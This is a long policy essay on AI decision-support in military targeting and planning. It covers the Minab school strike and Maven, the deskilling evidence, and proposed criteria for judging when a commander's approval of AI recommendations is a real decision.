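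*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted "wilfully", which the mission explains as recklessness. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". In other words, US forces aimed at the building on purpose and were reckless about what it was, but this is not a finding that they knew it was a school.

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Gulf News describes the crime as launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes describes it as targeting a civilian object. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The mission cited civil society organizations that considered verification failures, including reliance on outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation for the strike. Its report therefore adds little independent evidence about what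 was in the American database.

### Four explanations

The strike could have resulted from wrong data, a system that passed the data on, reviewers who didn't check it, or an organization that had removed checks. All four could have contributed, but the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

Wrong data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. Officials described the outdated record to both the New York Times and Bloomberg, though the two may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not be independent. But the satellite images don't depend on those officials, and they show that a label calling the building a Guard facility would have been wrong for years.

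The evidence that Maven passed the error on is thinner, because it comes mainly from Bloomberg's sources. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* appears to contradict them. Former military leaders told Semafor that the Guard compound would have been a deliberate target, which people select in advance using intelligence and satellite images. Semafor adds that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets.

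Both accounts can be true. People could have put the compound in the database years ago, and Maven could then have picked it for the first day's list. If so, Maven's recommendation contained no new information about what the building was. A reviewer who saw the recommendation beside the "Guard facility" record might have felt more confident, although both came from the same old entry.

Maven may still have influenced whether the site was on the first day's list and how US forces attacked it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also generated courses of action for the units carrying out strikes in Iran. Nobody has said publicly whether the school would have been on the list without Maven.

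The leaks about the Minab strike describe a label that nobody had updated, and none describes Maven misreading a picture of the school. Maven's accuracy at recognizing objects, which critics of the strike often cite, therefore has little bearing on the case. Air Force Times puts that accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Even a mediocre image detector might have helped if someone had used it to compare the label with a recent picture.

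The evidence against the reviewers is Bloomberg's report of overconfidence and the UN mission's finding that target verification failed. Officials also told the New York Times that the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the inquiry finds about AI. Statements blaming either people or Maven need some caution, because they may come from officials who want to keep Maven or from people who approved the target. Former officials interviewed by O'Connor said the AI systems largely did what their designers had programmed them to do, and the people using them may have been unable to keep up rather than careless.

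It is also unclear what "didn't check" means. A reviewer may have compared the target file with the official database and found that they matched, but that check couldn't catch an error in the database itself. To catch such an error, someone had to look at a recent image or find the analyst's note.

There is good evidence that the Pentagon had removed checks against civilian harm. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Pentagon ended a program for reducing civilian harm in 2025, months before the war. The program had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg linked the absence of civilian-harm specialists from the Minab review to staff cuts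 and decisions about the team's role.

It is less certain that a full team would have saved the school. Current and former officials told Allam that the canceled policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year, but they were judging many operations together. A specialist might have skipped a site that the records described as purely military. However, the December image showed people gathering outside a walled-off building, which is just what someone mapping civilians would look for.

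### Would a slower human process have made the same error?

The strike would probably still have happened if people had done the same steps more slowly. The record was wrong long before anyone was in a hurry, and the analyst's note went unread for years. In 1999, before Maven existed, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and US databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left about three years earlier.

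Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the time needed to prepare a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The manual process may not have included much checking. If one person took eight hours to compile a list of 1,000 targets, they would spend less than 29 seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to open an image and notice a wall. Manual work does give more people a chance to remember something odd about a site, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will.

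A slower process would have had a much better chance of catching the error if it had used the extra time to get new information. For example, if a rule had required staff to compare every fixed target with an image less than six months old, a reviewer would have seen the school's wall and entrance. Because the building was fixed, staff could have made this comparison weeks earlier without delaying the war.

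### Petraeus and the final call

David Petraeus, a retired general who led Central Command and the CIA, said on October 23 that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. He is probably right, since Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, and Bloomberg didn't report that software ordered the attack.

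But this leaves open whether the person who approved the strike assessed the target or only signed off on it. An officer who studied a recent image, mistook the school for a barracks and approved the strike would have made the final call, but so would one who approved a list of 1,000 sites without opening the file on this one. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says that relying on AI to select or justify targets can lead to wrong outcomes even if people make the final decisions.

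A commander who rejects a whole plan may have no good fallback. At Minab, anyone with a serious doubt about the building could have taken it off the target list and checked it later, because removing one fixed site would have had almost no effect on the campaign. The approvers probably lacked a reason to doubt, and the information that could have given them one was in an unread note and in satellite images.

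The inquiry's records could show how much judgment the reviewers used. They might show whether someone approved the school individually or as part of a list, how old the image on the screen was, and how many other sites the same people rejected. If the reviewers had removed dozens of sites because of nearby civilians, their mistake at Minab would look like the result of wrong or missing information, but if they had removed none, it would look more like they had approved targets without much scrutiny.

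### More AI as a remedy

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays another Bloomberg report, describes the main ones.

| Change | How it might have helped at Minab | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maven reassesses intelligence and flags inconsistencies | It could have compared the "Guard facility" label with images of a school | It can't correct the official database, so the wrong entry stays until a person fixes it |
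| Analysts get more public information about civilian activity | Local information could have shown that children used the building | Public information may be missing, old or deliberately false |
| Staff follow stricter rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike | A recent image could have prompted a second look | Staff may treat the refresh as a formality when there are hundreds of targets |

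Scale is a strong argument for using AI this way. No staff can keep rereading every file in a large target database, but software can compare all the files with new images and flag suspicious ones for a person to check. Suppose five of 1,000 targets have a wrong label. Software that catches 80% of wrong labels and mistakenly flags 5% of correct ones would flag about 54 targets, including four of the five with wrong labels. If reviewers spent an hour on each file, they would need about 54 hours instead of 1,000 and would have a good chance of finding those four errors.

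About 50 of the 54 flags would be false alarms, so reviewers might learn to dismiss them. The fifth wrong label would be among the 946 targets the software hadn't flagged, and those might get less attention than before because they appeared to have passed a check. If Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much before the strike, they could also trust the absence of a flag too much.

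AI checking is also a poor substitute for the people Central Command lost. The Washington Institute argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, and those with experience of civilian harm are more likely to. The software would be much more useful flagging possible problems for a team of ten than replacing nine of its members. Some defense officials and outside experts still worry that old or wrong intelligence could cause another deadly error.

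Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, favors a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Pausing the whole campaign would have been risky on the first day of the war, when Iran was about to fire back. A narrower pause might have been practical, with Central Command stopping attacks on fixed targets whose records were older than a set limit but continuing to strike missile launchers.

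An audit could also test the new version of Maven. Testers could give it only the data available before February 28, mix in other sites with wrong labels, and count how many it flags and how many the reviewers then remove. The other sites are essential because the developers made their changes with Minab in mind.

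## Could a headquarters still plan without the system?

Rejecting a whole plan takes more work than taking one building off a target list, because somebody has to produce another plan. In the strict sense, a headquarters depends on a planning system to the extent that it would be worse off if it refused or lost the system. The more it depends on the system, the worse the commander's alternatives are, and the further a plan may be from what the commander wants before the commander rejects it.

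Suppose the river-crossing brigade once planned by hand in 16 hours, and software cut this to six. Two years later the staff is out of practice and would need 30 hours by hand, so losing the software would add 24 hours to planning. Ten of those are hours the software had been saving, which is no reason to avoid it. The other 14 come from the staff's lost skill, which practice might have prevented. With 48 hours until the crossing, a 30-hour plan leaves the battalions 18 hours to prepare, instead of the 32 they would have had if the staff could still plan in 16.

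### Skills, posts, data and time

A headquarters without its system may lack any of four things, some of which take far longer to restore than others. The times below are rough estimates.

| What is missing | In the river crossing | How fast it could come back |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Nobody on the staff can work out how long the brigade needs to cross | Weeks or months of practice; longer for officers who never learned |
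| Posts | The brigade no longer has an engineer planner | Months to transfer an officer in; years to train one |
| Data access | Bridging and fuel figures exist only in the system | Minutes to days if the network returns; at once if somebody kept a copy |
| Time | The system fails 10 hours into the 16 available | Never, unless the commander can delay the crossing |

During a battle, a headquarters is likely to regain only its access to data, so it needs to have the people and skills in place before the system fails. The time it loses depends on what the staff was doing when the system failed. Officers who had sketched their own plan by the tenth hour can continue from the sketch, but officers who were waiting for the software have six hours to plan from scratch.

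Data access is also the easiest of the four for an enemy to attack. Delaporte (*Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, 2026) points out that AI support needs networks, data, computing power and electricity, all of which are early targets in war. Armies can reduce the risk by running models on vehicles and field computers, and Ukraine's Delta has kept working under persistent jamming. But a local model that receives no new reports will produce plans based on an outdated operational picture.

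A headquarters can also lose a system through a political decision, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Delaporte thinks AI models are largely interchangeable and that control lies with the platform connecting them to military data. If so, replacing Claude should be much easier than replacing Maven.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known recent evidence that AI erodes skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 doctors in Poland who had begun using AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. With samples of that size, the true drop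 could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

Critics doubt that AI caused all of the drop in detection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The study also didn't measure other changes in how the clinics worked. Osmani thinks three months is a very short time for a doctor with decades of experience to lose a skill, and suggests the doctors may only have changed their habits.

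van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to the interpretation. They argue that doctors with a reliable tool may move their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

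A larger Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. However, the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish drop. Those doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

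AI can also help people learn. In a study of just six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies.

The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when they did others without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. That would help a headquarters that had weeks to adjust. But a headquarters under attack would lose its system suddenly, while its staff were still used to working with it, so its position would be closer to that of the Polish doctors.

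Looking for growths on a screen is a lot like looking for vehicles in drone video, so the colonoscopy results are most relevant to analysts who might have to search video without Maven's yellow boxes. They are much less relevant to officers who write plans.

### Pilots and automated flight

Evidence from pilots is closer to planning, because automation has taken over much of their thinking as well as their handling of the controls. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even though only two ever practiced with all the automation off. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where a pilot must abandon a landing, and only one flew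 the whole route without an error.

The researchers also made an altimeter give false readings and switched off the automatic warning. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The five who never checked the other altimeters all strayed. Staff officers could make the same mistake if they noticed that a fuel figure looked odd but planned with it anyway.

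The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated the old way, so it can't show how much these pilots had lost. But its results agree with those of a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe. People in that study learned to fly on instruments and then stopped for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of position got significantly worse. Hand skills can also fade without practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that accuracy in a manual landing approach differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice.

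Some mental skills seem to fade faster than others. *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, compared 24 airline pilots, some of whom hadn't flown for up to two years. Their skills in collecting information, combining it and estimating values seemed more likely to fade than their skills in planning, predicting and communicating. With only eight pilots in each group, the finding is only suggestive. If it holds for staff officers, they would first lose the skills they need for mission analysis, which is also the work that software most readily takes over.

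An experiment with 46 university students tested planning directly. The students learned to calculate headings, distances and fuel for a flight with a manual calculator, then did five sessions two weeks apart. Scores fell from 70% to 50% in a group that always worked by hand, and from 77% to 37% in a group that used software for the middle three sessions and then went back to the manual method. Using the software evidently maintained manual skill less well than working by hand did. But the students were beginners who got no feedback, which may be why even the manual group got worse.

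Staff officers usually have hours to respond instead of seconds, and more chance than pilots to consult manuals and colleagues. But they get less real practice than airline pilots, who fly every week. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that some military tasks may never come up for real in anyone's career.

The bigger problem may be officers who never learn to plan by hand. Every pilot in Casner's experiment had learned to navigate without the computer. The crew of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the automation handed them control, had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude. The accident report named this as a contributing cause, according to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. An officer who has planned only with AI would be in a similar position if the AI failed.

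### What armed forces have done so far

Soldiers still learn to use a map and compass despite GPS, as Delaporte notes. The US Navy dropped celestial navigation from its officers' training and brought it back in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could attack GPS. A navigator with a sextant can work out a ship's position from the stars without a network, but even excellent planners need somebody to tell them where the enemy is and how much fuel there is. Training for planning without AI therefore has to include getting reports by radio or messenger and keeping a paper map.

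There is little public evidence on how well a staff plans after losing its AI mid-exercise. Even the detailed brigade case described below took place in a connected, unclassified training environment with no jamming.

Evidence that AI is already eliminating staff positions is also thin. The U.S. Army's 2025 *Letter to the Force* announced that the Army would cut 1,000 positions at its Washington headquarters and add AI to command posts. But both changes were part of a broad reorganization, and the Army said it was making the cut to put more soldiers in combat units. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force* gives 2027 as the target for AI-driven command and control at theater, corps and division headquarters. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (September 2026) still saw no sign of a revolution in office work at the Pentagon. The cuts to Central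 Command's civilian-harm team are a better example of lost positions, and a headquarters can't rebuild a team like that quickly.

### Four ways to keep the ability

| Practice | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plan by hand before opening the system | The commander's own view and a rough fallback plan | An hour or more of each planning cycle |
| Hold regular exercises without the system | The whole staff's skills, and knowledge of which data exist only in the system | Training days that the staff could spend learning to use the system well |
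| Keep a small separate planning cell | A few expert planners and a second opinion | Several posts, while everyone else may still get worse |
| Have AI draft orders from the officers' own plan | The ability to devise and explain a plan | Time to devise the plan and check the draft |

Planning by hand first also reduces anchoring on the software's answer. But an hour's sketch won't exercise every skill, and the supply officer, for instance, may not calculate anything.

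Exercises cover more people but have to be frequent. The 1971 study found serious losses after four months, and US rules don't let pilots fly on instruments after six months without practice. So an annual exercise is probably too rare, especially if officers change posts every two or three years. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and measure performance with and without it separately. A headquarters that did the same would learn its own equivalent of the 14-hour figure.

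A separate six-person cell would take up about 1% of the posts in a large division headquarters. It could make up for turnover by teaching newcomers, but only if it plans from original reports and the commander sometimes uses its plans.

The fourth practice comes from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division that trained at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains from its staff describe it in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer worked out the courses of action at a map, without asking AI for any. The plans officer then explained the chosen plan aloud for 20 minutes while software transcribed it. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had produced a first draft of the order in the Army's format. The brigade wrote three full orders this way, each in about 23 hours.

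The drafts contained wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (map lines that mark a unit's progress), made-up names for other map markings, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught the known errors, probably in part because they had been in the room and knew the plan. The captains were describing their own unit and had no comparison group, so their account can't show how much time the tools saved.

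The brigade would have lost little if the drafting tool had failed, because an officer who can explain a plan to a computer for 20 minutes can explain it to the battalion commanders instead. It was more vulnerable to a failure earlier in the process, when it used AI to extract tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order. That work involves collecting and combining information, the kind of skill that seemed to fade first in pilots. The captains recommend that staffs rehearse planning without their tools, and reading the division's order would be a sensible place to start.

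### Is spare capacity a waste?

Benjamin Jensen, a military strategy scholar and Army reserve officer, writes in American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) that AI agents can make staffs smaller and more effective. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that large staffs are too slow to keep up with an enemy that uses AI and are vulnerable to long-range strikes. On this view, a headquarters that keeps extra officers in case the software fails is slower every day and gives the enemy a bigger target.

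Whether practice at planning by hand is worth the time depends on how often the headquarters needs the skill. Suppose planning by hand first takes the brigade one extra hour per operation and prevents the 14-hour decline. The practice then saves more time than it takes if the system fails, or the commander rejects its plan, in more than one operation in 14, or about 7%. Counting hours probably understates the benefit, because losing 14 hours in a crisis can do more harm than losing one hour in each of 14 routine operations. But if the system almost never fails and its plans are nearly always good, the extra hour is mostly wasted.

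The system is more likely to fail against an equally automated enemy, because each side has a good reason to attack the other's network. The enemy gains less by attacking a headquarters that can plan without its system, and that headquarters has the advantage if both networks go down. An army that still wants smaller staffs could start by cutting the posts that mainly involve formatting documents and keeping slides consistent, since it can refill those quickly. It could cut officers who can plan a river crossing from a paper map last.

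## When does approval count as a decision?

A commander whose headquarters can still plan by hand has a good fallback, but may never think to use it and may simply sign whatever the software ranks first. Rules on military AI mostly cover who must approve, with much less on what that person must know or do for the approval to be a real decision.

### What the rules require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorizes the use of such a weapon must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, as Garamone reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group,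 complained to Congress that the directive doesn't define "appropriate levels" and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote.

Kahn points out that American policy uses the phrase deliberately and that the phrase fits the full range of military AI. The directive itself has a narrower scope. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the directive leaves out software that analyzes intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

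The 2023 text largely supports them because it applies to weapon systems, though its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that point out possible targets to an operator. The directive therefore covers a missile launcher whose own software suggests a target, but probably not a headquarters program that puts the same suggestion on a map. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. Even under that proposal, a tool that only drafts plans for river crossings would probably fall outside the directive.

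The directive's 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update it and ordered yearly reviews. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". A planning tool can respect the chain of command and still draw up every plan the commander sees, so the gap will remain unless an update widens the directive's scope.

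The law of war applies whatever tools people use. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. These duties therefore fall on planners as well as on the person who approves the attack. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

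Under the same article, if attacking any of several targets would bring a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose the river-crossing brigade could stop enemy reinforcements by hitting either a rail junction beside a market or a rail bridge in open country. If the software lists only the junction, a commander can pick the best option on the list and still fail to choose the target the rule requires. But the article sets no minimum time for checking, and it doesn't cover choices that have nothing to do with civilians, such as how many of the brigade's own soldiers to risk.

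The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, holds that AI may support human judgment in decisions about force but must not replace it. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo (2025) analyze how such systems can affect the judgment those laws require at several stages of targeting. Reviewing only the final approval would miss most of those stages.

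### What Congress has proposed and heard

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would close much of the gap in the directive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require guidelines for AI, including planning software, meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its answer. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favors oversight but thinks it will be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the tools improve.

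Senators introduced several more bills in May and June 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them and finds that nearly all require some form of human control but none fully defines it. Senator Mark Kelly's bill comes closest by requiring that commanders or operators understand the context in which a weapon operates. The bills leave open how much time, information and independence a person needs to exercise that control.

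A House bill from July would address independence by requiring commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, except in missile defense (Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026)). This would help if the AI had misread an image, but less if the other source was wrong, like the outdated record of the Minab school.

At a September 16 hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute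 for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none from the Pentagon.

Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, had testified to another committee in May that Maven's engineers worked beside its users to build tools that "amplify human judgment". Stanley's figures include a fourfold rise in users and an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption. They show that people rely on the software a lot, but not whether it amplifies their judgment or replaces it.

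### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give the most developed account of what human control requires. They set two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

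Suppose the brigade's software ranks crossing plans by speed and expected losses, but the commander also wants to keep the southern road open for refugees. The formula doesn't include refugees, so the ranking would be the same whether there were none on the road or 5,000. The ranked list fails the tracking condition, though the commander can fix this by asking about the road before approving a plan.

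Tracing can fail even when several people understand part of what is going on. The developer knows how much weight the formula gives to losses and the commander knows the river, but neither knows both, and the condition requires one person who could. The brigade might meet the condition by training an officer in how the formula works and having that officer brief the commander.

Neither condition requires the person who approves the plan to think about it. If the designers had included refugees in the formula and a trained officer understood it, a commander could meet both conditions and still click on the top plan without reading it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were writing about machines that act on their own, such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, where the main worry is that nobody is in control. A commander who approves a plan from a ranked list is formally in control,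 but the approval may add nothing.

### Seven criteria

The list below combines the proposals above with the research on agenda control and on how people use advice, and no law or directive contains it.

| Criterion | Question to ask about an approval | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Intent first | Did the commander state what mattered before seeing the options? | The Army's planning process; research on deciding before seeing advice |
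| Real alternatives | Did at least two workable options differ in purpose or method? | Obama's complaint about his three options for Afghanistan |
| Outside evidence | Did any important fact come from a source other than the system? | The House bill reported by Axios |
| Enough time | Could the commander have examined the parts most likely to be wrong? | Americans for Responsible Innovation; Just Security |
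| Key assumptions | Could the commander name what has to be true for the plan to work? | Kelly's bill |
| Tolerable fallback | Could the commander have refused without a disaster? | Romer and Rosenthal's model of school budgets |
| Readiness to change | Would different facts have led to a different choice? | The tracking condition, applied to the commander |

Commanders have long had trouble with hidden assumptions. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recounts the story of Croesus, an ancient king who asked an oracle whether he should attack Persia. The oracle answered that he would destroy a great empire. Croesus assumed this meant Persia and attacked, but the empire he destroyed was his own. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to ask what an AI system is supposed to be used for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its operators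 understand its output.

Readiness to change is probably the most important of the seven, and several of the others are mainly ways of making it possible. A commander who has stated an intent, knows the assumptions and has a fallback can respond to bad news. But readiness to change is also the hardest to observe, because it concerns what a commander would have done if the facts had been different.

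### Two approvals with the same record

In an invented example, two colonels command similar brigades on the same river. Each approves the software's top-ranked plan, a southern crossing. Both logs show that the file was open for 11 minutes and that the colonel approved the plan at 2:10 p.m. without changes.

Colonel Reyes wrote at 8 a.m. that she would accept a slower crossing to save lives and that the brigade had to keep the southern road open for refugees. When she saw the top three plans were all in the south, she asked for the best northern one. She knew the southern plan depended on the river staying below two meters, so she had a patrol measure it. Her staff could have had the northern plan ready in two hours, and she had told them to switch to it if the water rose. She didn't check the enemy company's position with any outside source.

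Colonel Lind had no view of his own before he opened the file. He compared three southern plans that differed only in their starting times and picked the one with the highest score. He didn't know about the two-meter limit. If he had refused all three, his staff would have needed nine hours to write another plan, and the brigade would have missed its deadline. He had the afternoon free and could have spent much longer on the file.

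Reyes made a substantive decision, even though she only partly met the criterion on outside evidence. Lind had enough time but met none of the other criteria, so his approval was ratification. If the river had risen to three meters that morning and the software had no data on the rise, Lind would have sent his brigade into deep water, whereas Reyes would have crossed in the north.

A better log could show some of this difference by recording when the commander stated an intent, which options the screen displayed, and which questions the commander asked. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping a readable record of the AI's reasoning for later audits, and the commander's part in the decision needs a record as well. Staffs could turn this into a formality too, for instance by having a junior officer write the intent each morning, but a timestamp would at least make it hard to add an intent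 after the decision.

### Why refusal rates mislead

Headquarters already log refusals, or could easily do so, which makes the refusal rate a tempting measure of human judgment. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. An officer refuses five of them, or 0.5%. That tells an inspector very little:

| What the officer does | Refused | Errors caught | Sound plans rejected | Errors approved |
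|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots a quarter of the errors | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Mistakes five sound plans for bad ones | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Spots every error | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 20 at random | 20 | About 0.4 | About 19.6 | About 19.6 |

Setting a minimum number of refusals wouldn't help. An officer who had to refuse 2% of 1,000 recommendations could pick 20 at random, and would probably catch one error or none.

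Refusing few plans, or none, as Reyes did, can also be a sign of good work earlier. Commanders who give clear guidance before the software generates any plans may have little to refuse. Others fix a bad plan by changing it, and a log that records only "approved" or "refused" would show that as an approval.

### Planting errors on purpose

The organizers of a reliance drill plant errors in the recommendations, so they can measure both how many errors an officer catches and how many sound plans the officer rejects. This is harder to measure in real operations, where an inspector usually doesn't know which recommendations were wrong.

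Two officers can refuse recommendations at the same rate but differ widely in how well they detect errors. Suppose an exercise includes 100 recommendations, 20 of them with a planted error, and two officers each refuse 18. The first refuses 16 of the flawed recommendations and two of the 80 sound ones, catching 80% of the errors. The second refuses four flawed recommendations and 14 sound ones. That officer catches only 20% of the errors while rejecting 17.5% of the sound recommendations, which is hardly better than chance.

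Twenty errors are too few to measure an officer's catch rate precisely. An officer who catches 16 of them could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A headquarters could pool several officers' results, though the pooled rate would describe the staff as a whole better than it would describe any one officer.

The test can also make reviewers look better than they are. People who know that a fifth of the recommendations may be wrong will check more carefully than people who see one error in 50. Organizers could reduce this problem by spreading the same 20 errors over 1,000 recommendations in several exercises. But they can plant only errors they have thought of, and the most dangerous ones may be those nobody expects. The organizers may also have missed real flaws in some of the "sound" plans, and an officer who spots one will wrongly lose points.

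Deciding also involves more than catching errors. An officer could find every wrong fuel figure and still accept a formula that gives too little weight to losses, because how much weight to give them is a question of values, with no known answer to check against.

A different exercise could test whether officers would change their decision if the facts changed. The organizers would give 40 officers the same ranked list, with the southern crossing at the top, and a file of original reports. In half of the files, a patrol reports a shallow river, and in the other half it reports three meters of fast water. If 90% of both groups approve the southern plan, their approval doesn't depend on the river. If 90% approve it with shallow water and 20% with deep water, most of them are deciding. The exercise tests only one fact at a time, so officers who respond to the river might still ignore the refugees.

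### Does any human decision meet the standard?

Commanders depended on their staffs long before AI. Commanders often approve plans in a hurry, with one serious option and no independent source of information. If the criteria rule out most decisions in military history, they seem useless for judging AI.

This objection is right that no approval will fully meet all seven criteria. The criteria are more useful for comparing approvals than for passing or failing them. Stanislav Petrov had too little time and outside evidence in 1983 to meet them all, but he still made a real decision because he was willing to contradict the computer. Researchers could apply the criteria to the same headquarters with and without software. If its approvals were just as weak without it, AI didn't cause the problem, though the problem would still be worth fixing.

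Applying the full test to every approval would also take far too long. A brigade that approves 200 things a day might apply it to the three that would be hardest to undo. For automatic missile defense, the test should apply to the decision to turn the system on.

### What if the machine's plan is better?

Reyes and Lind chose the same plan. If it works, the soldiers who survive the crossing will care little about which colonel thought harder about it. An army that insists on human judgment could even lose lives if that judgment makes good plans worse.

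That can happen with some tasks. Kahn gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The computer sets the angle of the aircraft, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. Requiring a pilot to approve each movement would be dangerous.

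But the Navy has a clear measure of success for a launch and can compare many launches. Battle plans rarely have a clear measure of success or many comparable cases. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few models of tactics or operations, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Suppose a planning tool succeeds 70% of the time and a human staff 60%. Researchers would need roughly 350 comparable operations, such as river crossings, by each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No war provides that many, so a commander usually can't know from results alone that the software's plans are better.

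People can also disagree about what counts as a good outcome, such as whether crossing six hours sooner is worth 40 more deaths, and past results cannot settle that.

If good evidence showed that a tool's plans were better for some kind of task, a commander could reasonably hand that task over. The commander should do so openly, in an order that states which plans the software may settle, what losses it may accept and when a person must step in. Issuing that order would be a substantive decision even if nobody carefully reviewed the individual plans. It would also be more honest than signing hundreds of plans without reviewing them, since a signature implies a review.

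### Testing systems that keep changing

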